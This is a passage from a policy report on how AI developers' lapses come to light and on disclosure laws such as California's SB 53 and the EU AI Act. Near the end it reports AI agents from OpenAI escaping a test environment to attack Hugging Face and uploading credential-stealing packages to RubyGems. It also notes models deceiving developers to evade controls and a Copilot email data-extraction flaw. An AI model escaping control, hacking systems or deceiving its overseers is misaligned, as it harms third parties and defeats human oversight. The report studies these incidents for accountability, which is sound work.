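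The table includes no ordinary business customer that bought an AI product, suffered harm and complained publicly. Pistachio was using Copilot, but it is a security company, and Korman had a professional interest in the flaw. Banks, insurers and hospitals may have had few failures worth reporting, or they may have settled them privately. If hidden lapses are common, most of them probably involve customers like these.

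Security researchers usually give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish, because early publicity would help attackers. Five months of silence about EchoLeak therefore doesn't show that Microsoft hid it. The audit-log case is different because Microsoft planned to stay silent even after the fix.

### Microsoft's consumer and business products

Microsoft sells to both consumers and businesses, so comparing its products removes some of the differences between companies. Most of the failures the press reported in its consumer products were in the AI's text or images, such as insults from Bing and disturbing pictures from Designer. Readers can understand such failures immediately, and reporters can often reproduce them at home.

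The failures in Microsoft's business products concerned access to information. An employee could read a file without leaving a record, or an outsider could extract data by email. Users would not notice these faults in an ordinary conversation with Copilot, and security specialists had to find and explain them. Coverage of the faults ran mainly in the technology press, while Bing's behaviour became general news.

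Business customers probably do get offensive or dangerous answers from Copilot sometimes, since the underlying models are often similar to those in consumer products. But an employee who gets one at work has less reason to post it online, and might reveal confidential information by doing so. Consumers also use AI differently. Microsoft says people ask its consumer products more than 50 million health questions a day. If one answer in a million were seriously harmful, that would be more than 50 harmful answers a day, and some of the people who received them would talk about it.

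The two Bing episodes give a closer comparison, because both involved a consumer chatbot from the same company. A user in India reported hostile replies in November 2022, and the press took three months to notice. When American reporters got similar replies in February 2023, the story spread within days. By then the chatbot had changed, more people were using it, and ChatGPT had drawn attention to chatbots. Even so, the November complaint was in English on a public forum, and it went almost unnoticed until reporters encountered the problem themselves.

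This supports the less-scrutiny explanation, but the type of customer doesn't fully explain which lapses drew attention. EchoLeak drew attention even though it involved a product sold to businesses, while the case in India drew little despite involving a consumer product. In all the well-covered cases, someone with an audience, or a reason to seek one, could use the product.

### What Microsoft's totals leave out

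Microsoft publishes more figures about its internal reviews than can be found for Amazon or Cohere. From July 2025 to June 2026, it reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, about 30% of which involved agents. Its Sensitive Uses programme received more than 450 cases. A product goes to this programme if it could seriously injure someone, restrict human rights or affect a person's legal status or life chances.

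Nearly 30% of the year's sensitive cases, or roughly 135, were custom systems that Microsoft was building for particular customers. About 28 of these were in healthcare and life sciences and 13 or 14 in financial services. These figures are useful because outsiders know very little about such systems.

Microsoft doesn't report how many products it rejected, delayed or changed because of a review, so its published totals could be the same whether it approved every product or rejected half of them. It also doesn't report how many approved products later failed, which would help show whether the reviews work.

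The depth of the reviews is also hard to judge. Microsoft's AI Red Team ran just over 100 operations in 2025. Even if each operation covered several products, most of the 2,500 releases probably relied on automated tests or tests by the teams that built them. Such testing may be reasonable for a small feature, but the 2,500 figure counts small features and major new agents equally.

In calendar year 2025, Microsoft's Security Response Center received over 11,000 reports of problems, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. That is about one in 18, but it is unclear whether all the reports concerned AI. If some concerned other Microsoft software, the ratio is little help in judging how Microsoft treats reports on AI.

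Microsoft also published a breakdown of cases, which appears to cover the 600 or so that it escalated:

| Result or type of harm | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Not a vulnerability, not a safety harm, or not reproducible | 39.9% |
| Disclosure of information | 21.3% |
| Other security problems | 23.1% |
| Harm from the AI's output or behaviour ("AI-derived harm") | 13.0% |
| Weakness in an extra layer of protection ("defense in depth") | 2.7% |

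On this reading, about 60% of the cases, or at least 360, involved a real weakness. Most were probably minor, and Microsoft may have published some of them as security advisories. The data are reportedly noisy and show only general proportions, but 360 is far more than the number of Microsoft's AI faults that made the news that year.

In the breakdown, security problems outnumbered harmful output by more than three to one, whereas most incidents in news reports involve toxic content or false information. This is partly because the centre attracts security researchers, who look for security problems. Still, the press seems to give a poor picture of the faults that specialists report to Microsoft.

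One category is "repudiation", which in computer security means that a person can deny an action because no reliable record of it exists. It made up 0.1% of cases, or about one case. The audit-log gap would fit this category, although Microsoft doesn't say how it classified the gap. If it was classified there, the annual figures count it as a single case, even though it left many customers with unreliable records.

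Microsoft does not separate the cases by consumer and business product, say how severe they were, or report how often it told customers. If it published all three, outsiders could compare the two kinds of product without relying on press coverage. The totals also leave out anything that nobody reported.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

The audit-log gap and the Indian test both went unrecorded for a time, although people inside Microsoft or OpenAI knew about each before the public did. In both cases, Microsoft's first response would have kept the matter quiet or left it in doubt. These cases prove that a company that sells mainly to businesses has had hidden lapses, and there are probably others that have not become public.

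But the cases can't show how many others there are, because they include only lapses that somebody exposed. Six known lapses could mean about 12 in all if half are detected, or about 120 if 5% are. Studying the six more closely would not help determine which total is right.

The cases are also a poor sample of lapses in general, for much the same reasons as the entries in incident databases. Comparing four or five cases from Microsoft with one from Cohere would be especially misleading, since Microsoft has many more products, customers and employees. The delays are a poor sample too, because a lapse that stays hidden for ten years can't yet appear in a table of lapses from the past four.

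A better estimate could come from flaws that more than one person finds. Biologists count fish this way. They mark and release one catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose one team of researchers finds 20 flaws in Copilot, another independently finds 15, and five are on both lists. The second team has rediscovered a quarter of the first team's flaws, so it has probably found about a quarter of all the flaws. That would put the total at 60, of which the two teams together have found 30.

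Korman's rediscovery of Bargury's flaw is one such overlap, but a calculation needs far more than one. Flaws also differ in how easy they are to find, so this method usually underestimates the total. Microsoft's response centre is much better placed to make an estimate, because it presumably knows which of its 11,000 submissions were duplicates. If it published the numbers of submissions and duplicates separately for Bing, the public Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot, researchers could begin to estimate how many flaws remain unreported in each.

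## Disclosure laws as a test

Microsoft can decide whether to publish such figures. A law that makes developers disclose their failures takes away some of that freedom, so it could test whether enterprise-focused developers have short records because few people are watching. If that is the reason, compulsory disclosure should lengthen their records proportionally more than those of developers that reporters already follow closely.

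In the example of the three imaginary firms, outsiders catch half of the lapses at Firms A and C but only a tenth at Firm B. If a new law raised the detection rate to 80% at all three, Firm A's expected number of recorded lapses would rise from 2 to 3.2 and Firm C's from 0.2 to 0.32, while Firm B's would rise eightfold, from 0.2 to 1.6. Firm B would still have a 20% chance of a clean record, compared with 73% for Firm C, so one clean year under the law would be only modest evidence of good conduct.

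The test works only if the law doesn't change how many promises the companies make and outsiders can see which company committed each lapse. The laws now in force in California and the European Union don't fully meet either condition.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

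Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. The developer must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

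Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they set thresholds for dangerous abilities, use outside assessors, protect unreleased weights and manage the risks of models that only their own staff use. With each new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent of outsiders' involvement. If they materially change the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.

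The attorney general enforces the law, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. AWS takes in that much about every three minutes. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), an earlier version of the bill set a maximum penalty of $10 million and required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed both provisions to address opponents' concerns.

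SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the framework. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that a company can in effect adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and change it as needed. But once a large developer publishes its plan, it violates the law if it breaks the plan or makes a materially misleading statement about following it. This lets the state enforce promises that developers could previously break without penalty.

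New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also cover safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the state's law does not protect whistleblowers. California protects employees whose work involves these risks, but not contractors.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

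The duties that the European Union's AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

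Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A developer can show that it complies by signing and following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which has a chapter on safety and security for systemic-risk models. The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code (*AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025).

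The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident is a weak point. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular use and never adapted it to general-purpose models. A model that breaks into a company's computers may cause none of the listed harms, since "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds the courts.

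### Which duties reach Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere

All three companies appear on the European Commission's list of signatories to the code, along with Aleph Alpha, IBM and Mistral. The code's safety chapter is relevant only to companies with a systemic-risk model, so a signature alone doesn't show which duties a company has.

| Duty | Amazon | Microsoft | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: training-data summary and copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
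| EU: risk assessment and incident reports for systemic-risk models | Probably | Probably | Uncertain |
| California: incident reports and short model reports | Only if it has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Same as Amazon | Probably not yet |
| California: published framework and risk summaries | Same condition, since its revenue is far above $500 million | Same as Amazon | Not in 2026, because its revenue was too low |

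Outsiders often can't tell whether a model such as Amazon's Ergo crosses the computing thresholds. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. If Ergo used all of its 1.1 trillion parameters for every token, it would pass California's threshold after about 15 trillion tokens. But many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. If Ergo used 50 billion, it would need about 330 trillion tokens to pass California's threshold, probably more than Amazon used. It would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 33 trillion, which is plausible. These estimates are rough, partly because they ignore later stages of training.

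Under California's SB 53, a model counts as deployed when its developer lets others use, copy or modify it. Amazon would therefore need the same reports for an open-weights release as for a hosted one.

Microsoft seems to expect these laws to apply to it. Its February 2026 framework covers models that fall under frontier laws, and its promise to publish material revisions within 30 days matches the deadline in California's SB 53. But SB 53 applies this duty to the company that trained the model, so if an OpenAI model inside Copilot caused a reportable incident, OpenAI would have to report it.

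Cohere is mostly outside the California law for now. Sacra estimates its 2025 revenue at $240 million, less than half the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer in 2026. If its recurring revenue grew by 165% over 2026, the annual rate would end the year near $640 million. Its actual revenue for the year would be lower, but could be close to the threshold. To qualify, Cohere would also need to train a large enough model, which its plan to build at the frontier makes more likely. Once it starts training such a model, it will have to report incidents regardless of its revenue.

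California's legislators knew they were leaving out companies like this. They wrote in *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Starting in 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also treats which companies to cover as an open question.

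### What the public can read

| Document | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| California safety frameworks and model reports | Anyone, though developers may redact trade secrets and security details |
| California incident reports | The Office of Emergency Services and the officials it shares them with |
| California summaries of risks from models used internally | The Office of Emergency Services |
| California's annual summary of incidents | Anyone, but it gives only combined figures without company names |
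| EU training-data summaries | Anyone |
| EU serious-incident reports | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The public documents mostly describe a company's plans, tests and data, while reports of failures go to officials. California exempts its incident reports from the state's public records law, so a reporter can't use that law to get them. The reports may also contain little detail, because a developer has to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether it involved internal use.

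Regulators could still use confidential reports to prevent harm. An official who received similar reports from two companies might recognise a shared weakness. But the Institute for Law & AI points out that California has no authority to pass a report on to other developers exposed to the same failure.

### What has emerged so far

California's first annual summary isn't due until 2027, and the AI Office appears not to have published a count of serious-incident reports. The early evidence therefore comes from published documents and a few incidents that became known in other ways.

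In February 2026 the Midas Project made the first public allegation under SB 53, accusing OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. Because the law requires large developers to follow their frameworks, a watchdog could present a disputed safety promise as a possible violation.

The biggest incident came in July, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal hacking test and broke into part of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Of the about 1,200 AI agents involved, 700 joined the attack. But California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

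OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly and told the AI Office. It did not do the same with an incident in May, when its agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public software library, and some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on the incident. This may not have been a violation, because the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

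Regulators have since become more active. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a spokesman for the Commission said in September that it could restrict or even recall models and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic.

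California's attorney general opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack and then subpoenaed OpenAI (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public about how unsafe its products are (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

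None of these actions is known to involve Amazon, Microsoft or Cohere. Regulators may be focusing on the same famous companies as the press, but OpenAI's models did break into another company's systems. The attack also had little to do with ChatGPT's popularity, because it began in OpenAI's internal testing and the model mainly responsible was one OpenAI did not intend to release. This fits the fewer-risks explanation better than the less-scrutiny one, since a developer with weaker models is less likely to have such an accident.

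### Grading Microsoft's training-data summary

Outside researchers can also grade the documents that disclosure laws require. Microsoft published a training-data summary for its image generator MAI-Image-2 on 19 March 2026, the same day it released the model. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, gave the summary 70.12% for transparency, a C+, and 46.2% for usefulness, a D+, in its assessment, *MAI-Image-2*.

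Microsoft mostly followed the official template and added some helpful fields, but it answered several important questions only in general terms. Its section on public datasets scored 30% for transparency. Its section on data collected from websites scored 80% for transparency but only 40% for usefulness. An artist might therefore learn roughly how Microsoft collected data, but not whether it had used their pictures.

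The grade measures the document, so it can't show whether Microsoft chose its data responsibly or whether the model is safe. But it is a kind of outside review that Microsoft does not receive in the Future of Life Institute's index. The EU requires a training-data summary even for models well behind the frontier, so researchers could compare Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and OpenAI using the same form.

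### Amazon's voluntary report

Amazon's report under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process shows what a company may disclose when it has more choice. The process invites AI companies to answer a standard set of questions, and the OECD publishes their answers. Amazon's report, submitted on 31 October 2025, focuses on its Nova models.

When asked whether it reports incidents publicly, Amazon replied that it takes "a structured approach" that balances transparency with security. It said it had procedures for sorting, escalating and resolving reported incidents, but did not list any incidents or say how many it had handled. It also said its automated defences deal with millions of threats a day, but that figure covers far more than AI.

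Amazon's report doesn't mention the tampering with Amazon Q three months earlier. The omission broke no rule because Amazon had focused the report on Nova, but it shows that a company can leave out an incident by choosing what its report covers.

Amazon also said it gives business customers "more detailed information" about its risk management through direct communications. This is some evidence that enterprise-focused developers make part of their safety case in private, but outsiders can't tell whether the extra detail concerns severe risks or only matters such as data security.

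The voluntary report and California's compulsory one both give the public little detail about incidents. Amazon could answer in generalities because nobody required specifics. SB 53 requires developers to report qualifying incidents, but very few incidents qualify, and the public doesn't see the reports.

### Why the laws cannot yet settle the question

The high threshold is the most serious problem. California counts the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model only if it results in death or injury. Catastrophic harm counts only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

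As publicly described, none of the eight documented cases at Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere would have qualified for reporting under SB 53. The gap in Copilot's audit logs caused no deaths, and the code planted in Amazon Q did not work. Even if the law had been in force since 2022 and every company had obeyed it, the state would probably have received no report of these cases.

Such a law can barely change the overall detection rate. Suppose 1% of Firm B's lapses are serious enough to report, and the law exposes all of them. Firm B's detection rate then rises from 10% to 10.9%, and its expected number of recorded lapses rises from 0.2 to 0.218. That change is too small to detect in a few years of data.

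Disclosure laws can also miss incidents in private installations, which are already among the hardest to monitor. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. Cohere says it can't see what its models do on a customer's own machines, so it would have nothing to report unless the customer told it. A bank that only uses the model doesn't have to report incidents to the state, although any member of the public may.

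Confidentiality hides the company names needed for the comparison. If California announces in 2027 that it received six reports, readers won't be able to tell whether all six were about OpenAI or none were. The state could separate incidents in consumer products from those in business products without naming companies, but the law covers so few companies that readers might guess which ones it meant.

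The laws may also change what companies promise. SB 53 punishes a large developer for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to remove firm commitments. Microsoft loosened its testing schedule about a month after the law took effect. There is no evidence that the law caused this, but if other developers do the same, their records could stay short because they promised less. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticizes SB 53 for producing "disclosure of intentions" without verifying that companies comply.

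Outside audits could provide that check, but California does not yet require them. It has passed two laws to accredit or register AI auditors, and the register doesn't start until 2029, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). In November 2026 the state government recommended compulsory independent testing, wider incident reporting and the power to order a dangerous model shut down (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These proposals are not yet law.

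The Institute for Law & AI has suggested changes that would make disclosure laws a much better test. Developers would have to report observable events, such as a model getting around its controls or carrying out a cyberattack, whether or not anyone was hurt. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the computing threshold. Developers would also have to keep reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so they could no longer avoid reporting by failing to look. Cohere would still be exempt until it started to train a model above the threshold, unless California also changed which companies count as frontier developers.
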